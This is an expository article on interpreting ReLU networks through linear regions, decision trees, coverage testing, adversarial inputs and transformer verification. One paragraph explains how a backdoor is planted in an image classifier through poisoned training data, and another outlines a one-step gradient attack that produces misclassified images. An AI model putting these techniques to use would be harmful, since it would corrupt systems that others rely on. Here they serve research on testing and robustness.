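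A ReLU network can be converted into an equivalent decision tree, but that doesn't mean anyone can understand the network by reading the tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence formally for feedforward ReLU networks, and *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) had already given an algorithm, EC-DT, for the conversion. The tree is essentially the one that symbolic execution produces.

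One reason is the size of the tree. Aytekin acknowledges that 64 filters in the first layer produce at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, treat this as an advantage of networks, because M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves when the branches share parameters. On this view, a network is a compressed tree, and writing out the whole tree loses the only short description of it.

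A single path is also hard to read. A node in an ordinary decision tree tests one quantity, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000, while a node in a network's tree tests a weighted sum of all the inputs. According to *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), 2N linear inequalities define the region around an input in a network with N hidden units. For ReLUs, half are always true, which leaves one per unit. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls each inequality a "decision feature" and counts all of them as part of the explanation of the input.

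For the 128-unit MNIST network, the explanation of one image would then consist of 128 inequalities, each with 784 weights and a constant, for a total of 100,480 numbers. These are the hidden layer's weights and biases, because in a network with one hidden layer each inequality is a row of the weight matrix with its bias. The explanation is therefore a copy of the hidden layer plus a list of which units are on.

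In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) accept much of this. They write that the trees are about as complex as the networks, so their interpretability "remains theoretical" unless someone simplifies them. Their algorithm, RENTT, avoids the exponential size by building only the branches that the training data reach. On three small tabular datasets, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for EC-DT. Extrapolating from these results, Monke and colleagues expect RENTT to need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 hidden units.

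A tree built this way matches the network only on inputs that its existing branches cover. An input with a new activation pattern needs a new branch, which the program can add only by using the network again. By Sattelberg and colleagues' count, nearly every new MNIST image would need a new branch, so the tree would be a record of the images the network has already processed.

Monke and colleagues make a leaf readable by multiplying each input value by its slope and reporting the product as that input's contribution to the output. This is exact, whereas popular methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate contributions by varying the inputs. When Monke and colleagues trained networks on simple functions with known answers, only their method gave the expected contributions.

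However, exact contributions can change abruptly at a border. Here are two inputs to the seven-unit network, one on each side of the line a = 2b.

| Input | Formula | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3.1) | 3a + 2b − 16 | 18 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| (6, 2.9) | a + 6b − 16 | 6 | 17.4 | 7.4 |

The two rows have almost the same inputs and outputs, but a matters more in the first row and b in the second. Both rows are correct. Explaining which input matters near these points probably requires looking at more than one region.

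### How alike are neighbouring regions?

If neighbouring regions had nearly the same formula, a person could treat a group of them as one. When an input crosses the border of a single unit, the formula changes by a multiple of that unit's preactivation, and this multiple may be small.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested this on CIFAR images with ResNet18 and an eight-layer network, VGG8. Their program starts at an image, picks a direction, and computes how far it must go for each unit's preactivation to reach zero. It moves just past the nearest of these points and repeats the process. It followed 1,024 closed paths this way, each from a training image through slightly shifted copies of it and back.

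Along each path, the program counted regions and measured how far the output strayed from a straight line between neighbouring copies, which Gamba and colleagues call absolute deviation. The two numbers were only weakly related, if at all. Their rank correlation was between −0.15 and 0.27 in every setting, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They would have risen and fallen together if regions were a good measure of how nonlinear a network is.

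The region count also changed inconsistently as the task got harder. As Gamba and colleagues replaced more of the training labels with random ones, the number of regions along these paths rose in ResNet18 and fell in VGG8. Deviation rose in both networks with almost every increase in random labels.

In a further experiment, they trained ResNet18s of different widths on data where 20% of the labels were wrong. As the width grew, the test error first fell, then rose until the network was just large enough to fit every training label, and then fell again. Deviation peaked with the error and then fell with it, while the number of regions kept growing, so the largest networks had the most regions but computed functions closer to a straight line than the networks at the peak did.

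Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more similar in large networks. This is plausible, but they infer it from the deviation instead of comparing the regions' formulas. A fine zigzag around a straight line would also have a low deviation, even though its slope would change sharply at every border. They mention a more direct comparison by Zhang and Wu (2020), which found that regions next to a validation image contributed equally to the network's prediction, but that study used small networks.

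Sattelberg and colleagues looked for similar formulas across the whole dataset. For each of the ten outputs, they collected the affine formula the network used on each training image and clustered these formulas. For each test image, they then found the cluster closest to the image's own formula and used the cluster's average formula instead. The table gives the percentage of test images that this procedure classified correctly.

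| Formulas per output | One hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network's own | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |

The first column is good evidence of redundancy. A single formula per output, which is a linear classifier, gets 86.8% of the digits right, so this network is close to linear on MNIST.

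The Inception-v3 column is harder to interpret. One formula per output does no better than guessing, but ten give 96.6%. To choose among the ten, the procedure first has to run the original network on the image and see which formula it uses, so the ten formulas can't replace the network. The choice itself may also reveal most of the answer. If one cluster for the output "4" consists mainly of formulas from images of fours, an image whose formula falls in that cluster is very likely a four. Sattelberg and colleagues say that they have no way to simplify a network using its clusters, and that MNIST may be unusually easy because it is nearly linear.

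Work by Trimmel and colleagues (2021), which Gamba and colleagues describe, comes closer to replacing the network. It extracts only the regions that contain training data, and these recover part of the original network's performance. Those regions therefore contain some, but not all, of what a network has learned.

### The polytope lens

A more ambitious proposal uses regions as the basic units for explaining networks. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network has learned in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in this field usually study single neurons or directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that both approaches have problems because they ignore the nonlinear steps.

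Many units are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles. Directions in a layer's activations often have a clearer meaning, but that meaning can depend on the length of the activation vector. Multiplying all the outputs of a layer by the same positive number doesn't change their direction, so in a fully linear network the predicted class should stay the same too. When Black and colleagues did this to the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah instead, because the scaling had pushed some units in later layers across their thresholds.

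A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over a limited range, and Black and colleagues propose describing that range with polytopes. These polytopes are activation regions in the space of one hidden layer's outputs, and the units from that layer onward determine their borders. Inside one polytope, the rest of the network is affine, so directions behave as they would in a linear network.

They derive three predictions from this:

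1. A direction with several meanings should pass through several groups of polytopes, each with one meaning.
2. Borders should be denser where the meaning changes.
3. Polytopes should mark where a direction stops representing what it normally does.

They tested these on image classifiers and language models by grouping polytopes, counting borders between the activations of different images, and scaling activations. They report that groups of polytopes picked out single meanings where directions did not, and that the density of borders reflected boundaries in meaning.

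The second result fits Özkan and Hirsch's later measurements on tumour data, where training moved borders from within the two classes to the space between them. The first is weaker support for polytopes than it seems, because the meaning belongs to groups of polytopes. Black and colleagues compare polytopes to atoms and groups of them to molecules. A single polytope is usually far too small to stand for anything, and a researcher has to choose a clustering method to decide where each group ends. Any method that groups similar activations might find similar clusters without using polytopes, so clustering by polytope needs to be compared with clustering by activation.

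Black and colleagues warn that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions, and worth the trouble only if they predict more. Few researchers have taken up the proposal since. In December 2022, three of the group, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, published early results on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a long list of directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders became one of the most widely used tools in the field over the next two years. This doesn't refute the polytope lens, since the network's answer still changes from cougar to cheetah, but researchers evidently found a list of directions easier to work with.

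### Coverage, borrowed from software testing

Software testers rarely try to run every path either. Instead, they measure coverage, the share of a program's lines, branches or paths that their tests have run. Line coverage is useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same matrix multiplications. In 2017, Kexin Pei and three co-authors proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

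DeepXplore is a testing tool that takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until they disagree. It is also designed to turn on units that no earlier test has turned on. A disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the altered inputs. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including networks that steer cars and detect malware.

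The following counts show how demanding neuron coverage is. They give the numbers of things to cover in the first 32 units of the MNIST network when the threshold is zero.

| Criterion | What the tests must achieve | Items |
|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage | each unit on at least once | 32 |
| branch coverage | each unit on at least once and off at least once | 64 |
| path coverage | each possible activation pattern at least once | 4,294,967,296 |

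All 2³² patterns occur, so some input turns on all 32 units and another turns them all off. The first input alone could achieve full neuron coverage of this layer, and the two together could achieve full branch coverage, while visiting only two of the four billion regions. These inputs might not look like digits, but the definition doesn't require them to.

Neuron coverage is a crude measure, but it would still be useful if raising it exposed more faults. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in 2020 by generating altered images with and without an incentive to raise coverage. Higher coverage tended to go with fewer faults found. It also made the images less natural and concentrated the networks' wrong answers on fewer classes. A test generator can turn on a rarely used unit by making an image strange without making it a better test.

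Later work has mostly supported this criticism. In 2022, Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella compared methods for choosing which inputs to test first, using more than 32,000 trained networks. They confirmed an earlier finding that simple measures of the network's own uncertainty, such as a low probability for the predicted class, outperform neuron coverage. Other researchers have tried to repair neuron coverage. In December 2021, Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang proposed a criterion based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed rather than on counting units one by one, which takes it further from the branches and paths of a program.

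Testers of ordinary programs know that even complete path coverage can miss errors, because no measure based on a program's branches can reveal a branch the programmer left out. Suppose the shop also promised 100 off any order over 500, but the programmer forgot to include this discount. Tests with prices of 40, 75 and 120 cover all three feasible paths and give the right results, 45, 75 and 100. But an order of 600 follows the same path as the order of 120, so the customer pays 580 instead of 500.

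Nobody writes a network's branches case by case, so the nearest equivalent of a missing branch is a kind of input that was missing from the training data. The network still has a formula for such an input, just as the shop's program has one for 600. Testing n₀ + 1 points in the region would reveal that formula exactly, but whether it is right depends on what the input shows, so a tester has to think of the missing case and label it.

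An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding altered images to its training data, so that the trained network misclassifies any image containing a chosen mark, such as a small sticker. Ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor because their images don't contain the mark. Unlike a forgotten discount, a backdoor is present in the network's weights, and complete path coverage combined with the n₀ + 1 tests would include inputs that trigger it. But a tester would have to recognise those inputs among billions of others, most of which look like noise.

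### Where adversarial inputs lie

Adversarial inputs are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. If they were usually in the same region as the original input, the network's formula for that region would be enough to find them or rule them out.

The adversarial input closest to the original may lie outside the original's region. In the seven-unit network, for instance, the sign change nearest to (6, 4) lies across a border. In some regions, such as the flat rectangle around the origin, the output never changes sign. So it can't be true in general that, as Schlüter and Nolte say, the adversarial inputs symbolic execution finds in the original's own region are much more similar to the original than those found by other methods.

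Another approach is to check whether any borders between regions lie near an input. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) gives an algorithm for computing an upper limit on the number of regions in a ball around a data point. Like a verifier, the algorithm bounds every unit's preactivation to find which units might switch between on and off inside the ball. If C units might switch, the ball meets at most 2^C regions, so if C is zero, the whole ball lies in one region.

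They applied this to small networks that distinguish zeros from fours in MNIST images shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels. During 20 epochs of training, the number of images whose surrounding ball lay in a single region almost always grew. Any adversarial input inside such a ball is in the same region as the image, so a simple formula can find it. But balls around training images also tended to have higher upper limits on the number of regions than balls around arbitrary points. Training moves borders away from the images themselves, but the borders remain more crowded near the images than elsewhere. The actual numbers of regions could be much lower than these upper limits.

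Özkan and Hirsch's tumour data provide the best comparison with an actual count of crossings in the studies described so far. In their network with two layers of 64 units, a straight segment between a malignant and a benign sample crossed about 71 borders before training and about 84 afterwards. If the borders were evenly spaced, a change one tenth as long would cross about eight, and a change would need to be shorter than about 1/84 of the segment to stay inside one region on average. These segments join real samples, but an attacker would choose the direction more carefully, so the numbers for adversarial inputs could differ.

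The slopes at the original input are useful even far outside its region. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors described an attack that computes the slopes once, at the original image, then shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever increases the error. With shifts of a quarter of the brightness range, a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST images. Shifting each of 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the image a distance of 0.25 · √784 = 7, while two typical MNIST digits are only about 10 apart. The altered image is almost certainly many borders away from the original, yet the slopes from the first region still gave a direction that led to misclassification.

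Goodfellow's explanation was that networks are too linear. In a linear formula, tiny shifts in hundreds of inputs add up to a large change in the output. This partly agrees with the evidence that neighbouring regions often have similar formulas. However, attacks that recompute the slopes after each of many small steps are considerably stronger. They can defeat networks trained to resist the one-step attack, so the slopes do change enough along the way to matter.

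For large networks, a region's formula alone is therefore probably not enough to determine whether an image has an adversarial neighbour. ResNet18 has millions of ReLUs, so even an invisible change to a photograph probably crosses some region borders. The formula at the photograph gives an attacker a good direction to try first, but showing that no attack will succeed requires bounds that hold across all the nearby regions.

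## Does the analogy apply to today's language models?

The analogy doesn't apply exactly, because the match between regions and paths depends on the network consisting only of affine steps and ReLUs. Today's language models also multiply, divide and exponentiate numbers that depend on the input, so they generally have no linear regions. But they do make some discrete choices, which resemble a program's branches more closely than a ReLU does.

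### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each vector separately, like a small network with one hidden layer. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token.

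The attention block computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's vector. It scores one token against another by taking the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. The softmax function turns a token's scores s₁, …, s_N into weights e^(s_j)/(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N)), which add up to 1. The output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

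| Operation | Piecewise linear? |
|---|---|
| turning tokens into vectors, and the last vector into scores | yes |
| adding a block's input to its output | yes |
| ReLU | yes |
| GELU | no, a smooth curve |
| SwiGLU | no, a product of two terms that vary |
| attention scores | no, a product of query and key |
| softmax | no, exponentials and a division |
| averaging the values | no, a product of weights and values |
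| normalisation | no, a division by the vector's size |

For a small example of attention, suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. If the tokens are 1 and 2, the second token's scores are 2 and 4, and its output is 1.88. If both tokens are 0, the output is 0. An affine function that matched both outputs would give 3.76 for the tokens 2 and 4, but attention gives almost exactly 4.

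Normalisation keeps the numbers in a vector from growing or shrinking too much. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same output.

GELU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU. It multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives its second derivative as φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the bell curve, so GELU bends everywhere except at two points. But for positive x, GELU differs from x by at most e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), which is 0.0044 at x = 3, and it is just as close to 0 at x = −3. A GELU unit is therefore nearly on or nearly off unless its preactivation is close to zero, so activation patterns still describe it fairly well.

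Linear regions describe SwiGLU less well. A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums, u and v, and outputs u·v/(1 + e^(−u)). When u is large, this is close to u·v, so even a unit that is fully on multiplies two quantities that depend on the input.

Openly documented models from 2025 use these smooth functions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two gpt-oss models use RMSNorm, softmax attention and a SwiGLU variant that also limits how large values can get. Google's Gemma 3 uses an approximation of GELU, according to *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025).

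If all parts of a model are smooth in this way, the model has either one linear region or none. Softmax, GELU, SwiGLU and RMSNorm (with the small constant that prevents division by zero) are analytic functions, so their values on any small ball determine their values everywhere. Combining them gives another analytic function, so a model that is affine on one small ball is affine everywhere.

### A linear map for one input

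For a fixed activation pattern, a ReLU network reduces to a single matrix product. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* does something similar for Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. It runs each model on one text, then freezes the nonlinear factors at the values they took for that text. This leaves a linear map that gives the model's output for that text.

A frozen ReLU network is correct on a whole region, but a frozen transformer is guaranteed to be correct only at the input used to freeze it. For example, a ReLU frozen at 1 is correct for every positive input. A GELU frozen at 1 multiplies its input by Φ(1) = 0.84, so at x = 2 it gives 1.68, while the actual GELU gives 1.95.

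### Counting the pieces of an approximation

One can also approximate a smooth network by a piecewise-linear one and count the regions of the approximation. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) describes how Hu and colleagues proposed this count as a measure of complexity. They replace the curved activation function in each hidden unit with straight pieces and aim for as few regions as possible.

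The number of regions depends on how accurate the approximation has to be. The error of a straight piece grows with the square of its length, so reducing the allowed error by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as many pieces per unit. That multiplies Goujon and colleagues' upper bound, (κW)^(L·n₀), by 10^(L·n₀), which is a million for three layers and two inputs. We can use these counts to rank networks at a fixed accuracy, but a smooth network has no number of regions independent of the accuracy chosen.

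Gamba and colleagues measured absolute deviation from a straight line, which avoids this problem because it doesn't require dividing the network into pieces first. They used it only on ReLU networks, but the definition also works for smooth ones.

### Regions of a simplified transformer

Dividing all the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, and letting τ approach zero makes softmax piecewise constant. All the weight then goes to the token with the highest score. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) studies this limit with tropical geometry.

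If the keys are fixed, a query q selects the key k with the largest q·k. The queries that select a given key satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex cell. Su and Liu show that these cells make up a power diagram, which assigns each location to the point with the smallest squared distance after subtracting a fixed weight for each point. Here the points are the keys, and each key's weight is its squared length, because ‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k is smallest when q·k is largest. No query selects a key that lies in the interior of the convex hull of the others.

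The output on each cell is the winning token's value, so it jumps at the border between two cells. Attention at zero temperature shares these jumps with the shop's program, but not with a ReLU network.

A layer usually has several attention mechanisms, called heads, working in parallel. For L layers, H heads per layer, vectors of d numbers and a text of N tokens, Su and Liu show that the maximum number of linear regions grows like

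N^(min(H, d − 1)·L)

as the text gets longer and everything else stays fixed. With 8 heads and 10 layers, doubling the length of the text multiplies the maximum by about 2⁸⁰, provided d is at least 9. In one layer, each head selects one of N keys, so H heads have at most N^H combinations. The exponent stops growing at d − 1 because the selection depends only on the direction of the vector, and directions in d dimensions have d − 1 degrees of freedom.

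The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The temperature is zero.
- Only one token's vector varies, while the keys stay fixed.
- The feed-forward blocks use ReLUs, and there is no normalisation.
- For the upper bound, no function that defines a border in a later layer is zero throughout a region of the earlier layers.
- For the lower bound, the feed-forward blocks have at least 2·min(H, d − 1) units, and at least min(H, d − 1) heads have queries with two or more numbers.

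In a real transformer, changing the text changes the keys as well as the queries, so even at zero temperature the borders in the first layer are generally quadratic instead of flat.

Su and Liu also bound the error of the simplification. At any temperature, the token with the highest score gets the largest weight, so the cells stay the same. If the winning score is ahead of every other by at least δ, the output differs from the winner's value by at most

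D·(N − 1)·e^(−δ/τ),

where D is the largest distance from that value to any other token's value. With 1,000 tokens and τ = 1, a lead of 10 limits the error to 0.045·D. A lead of 5 gives 6.7·D, which is useless because a weighted average can never be further away than D. The simplified model is therefore a good description of heads that concentrate on one token, but the theorem says little about heads that average over many.

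### Experts as program paths

Many large language models have an explicit branch in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with several alternatives, called experts. A router gives every expert a score for the current token, and only the k experts with the highest scores run.

Routing between experts is more like an if-statement in ordinary software than a ReLU is, because the router selects which weights the model uses next. The output can also jump when two experts swap places at the cutoff, because their scores are equal there but their outputs generally differ.

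The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and selects 4 of them for every token. In one layer, the number of possible selections is

C(128, 4) = 128·127·126·125/24 = 10,668,000.

Over all 36 layers, one token has 10,668,000³⁶ routing combinations, or about 10²⁵³. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 10^253,011. The smaller model selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which gives about 10¹⁰⁹ combinations per token.

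These numbers count syntactic paths, which may include paths that no input follows. Considered separately, a router in the larger model can probably make all 10,668,000 selections. Its input has 2,880 numbers, far more than the 128 experts, so if its weight vectors are linearly independent, there is an input that produces any given ranking of the experts. But each layer's input depends on the layers before it, and real text may not produce every possible vector, so the number of combinations that occur could be much smaller.

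Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, combine routing with ordinary region counts. For one layer with N experts of H ReLUs each and d inputs, they give the upper bound

C(N, k)·[C(kH, 0) + C(kH, 1) + … + C(kH, d)],

assuming that all borders are in general position. The first factor counts the selections. The second is the hyperplane formula for the kH units that run. With four experts of three units, two of them selected, and two inputs, the bound is 6·22 = 132. An ordinary layer with six units has at most 22 regions, although about as much computation goes into each input.

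When k is at least 2, however, the pieces the formula counts are not quite linear regions. Each selected expert is affine on a piece, but the layer adds up their outputs using softmax weights that change with the input, so the sum usually isn't affine. If the router selects only one expert, its weight is always 1, and the pieces are linear regions. The experts in gpt-oss use SwiGLU instead of ReLUs, so only the count of selections applies to them.

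### Text generation is a loop

A single pass through a transformer has no loop, but text generation does. Softmax turns the model's final scores into a probability for each possible next token. A program samples one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b generates more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average. It selects experts in each of its 24 layers for every token, so an average answer involves more than 480,000 selections.

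The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so there are about 10⁵³ possible continuations of ten tokens and 10^5,303 of a thousand tokens. Checking feasibility doesn't shorten this list unless the program discards unlikely tokens before sampling, because in exact arithmetic softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The important difference between continuations is their probability, which the path conditions of symbolic execution don't measure.

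The gpt-oss models can also search the web and run Python code. The results become part of the text for the next pass, so the path also depends on software and websites outside the network.

### Most regions contain no text

The inputs of a language model are also separate points, not a continuous space. Each token has one fixed vector, so the gpt-oss vocabulary provides 201,088 points in a space of 2,880 dimensions. If 64 ReLUs with independent weights divided this space into 2⁶⁴ regions, at most about one region in 92 trillion could contain a token's vector. Vectors in later layers depend on the preceding text, so there are many more of them, but still finitely many if the length of the text is limited.

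Digital images are a finite set too, but a brightness halfway between two stored values is still a brightness, whereas the vector halfway between those for "cat" and "Tuesday" doesn't represent a word. Almost all the inputs covered by a proof about every vector near a token's vector are therefore ones that no text can produce. This raises the question of whether to list the texts instead of the regions.

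### When listing the inputs is better

A small enough model can be run on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, no feed-forward block and no normalisation. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. They compared running every input with shorter proofs that the model answers at least a certain share of the inputs correctly.

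The shorter proofs rely on how the models work. The head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. On average, each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

One of the proofs checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. We can see why this is enough by ignoring the order of the numbers and fixing the largest and the last. The lead of any wrong answer over the right one, multiplied by the positive softmax denominator, then has the form A + g(s) + g(t), where s and t are the two remaining numbers. If the model is right when both are s and when both are t, then A + 2g(s) and A + 2g(t) are negative. Their average is A + g(s) + g(t), so it is negative too, and the model is right on the input containing both s and t. The proof deals with order by assuming the worst arrangement.

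The number of cases in this proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs group together the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case within the group each time. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

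Listing the inputs is better here for anyone who only wants to know the accuracy. It takes 2⁴⁷ operations, which a processor performing 10 trillion per second finishes in about 14 seconds, and the answer is exact. The cubic proof takes about four million times less work but leaves nearly 5% of the inputs unaccounted for.

With 20 numbers instead of four, there are 2¹²⁰ inputs. Running the model on all of them would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. So a proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could list, if someone understands the model well enough to group them.

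That is hard to do for larger models. Wherever the explanation leaves out a small part of the computation, the proof must allow for the largest error that omission could cause. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately, the worst-case errors multiplied and the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was small. They expect the same problem in deeper networks and call it an open question whether the method can scale.

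Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a feed-forward block with ReLUs. Their models compute the remainder of a + b after division by 59. The attention weights are constant, so apart from the ReLUs everything is linear, and the models really do have linear regions. But the explanation doesn't go through them one by one. It treats the main model's 512 units as rectangles that approximate the area under a curve,

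∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a candidate answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of this approximation in time proportional to the number of weights, without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Running them would have been easy, so the value of the result is as a test of the explanation. Their target was also modest, since any relative error below 100% counted as a success.

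*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two further papers that use compact proofs, and describes the same tension between short proofs and tight bounds.

### Verification of transformers

Most verifiers for transformers, like those for image networks, bound the output for all small changes to one input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls this field underexplored and names two main difficulties, softmax and the products in attention. Earlier work removed the first difficulty by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, but the solver still had to handle quadratic constraints because of the products.

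A verifier needs tight bounds on the weighted average that attention computes. Suppose three tokens have the values 3, 1 and 0, and each score can be anything from 0 to 1. No weight can exceed 0.576. Applying this limit to each weight separately gives an upper bound of 3·0.576 + 1·0.576 = 2.30 on the average. But two weights can't both be 0.576, because they would add up to more than 1. The true maximum is 1.94, which occurs when the first score is 1 and the others are 0.

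*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the maximum always occurs when every score is at one of its limits. After sorting the tokens by value, a verifier only has to check the cases where the first few scores are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower ones. For N tokens, that is about N cases instead of 2^N. No method that uses only the limits on the scores can give a tighter bound. The resulting verifier proved more properties than earlier methods, but the test models classified small images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

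Other work tries to prove statements about a model's internal mechanisms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observation about one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention. It then proves that the observation holds for every input in a bounded neighbourhood by passing a description of the whole neighbourhood through the transformer's blocks.

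*BlockCert* (2025) applies its method to a language model, TinyLlama. It replaces each block of the model with a simpler version and measures how far the two differ. It then combines these errors into a bound for the whole model, using a theorem checked with the proof assistant Lean. But it measures the errors only on sample texts, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for other texts.
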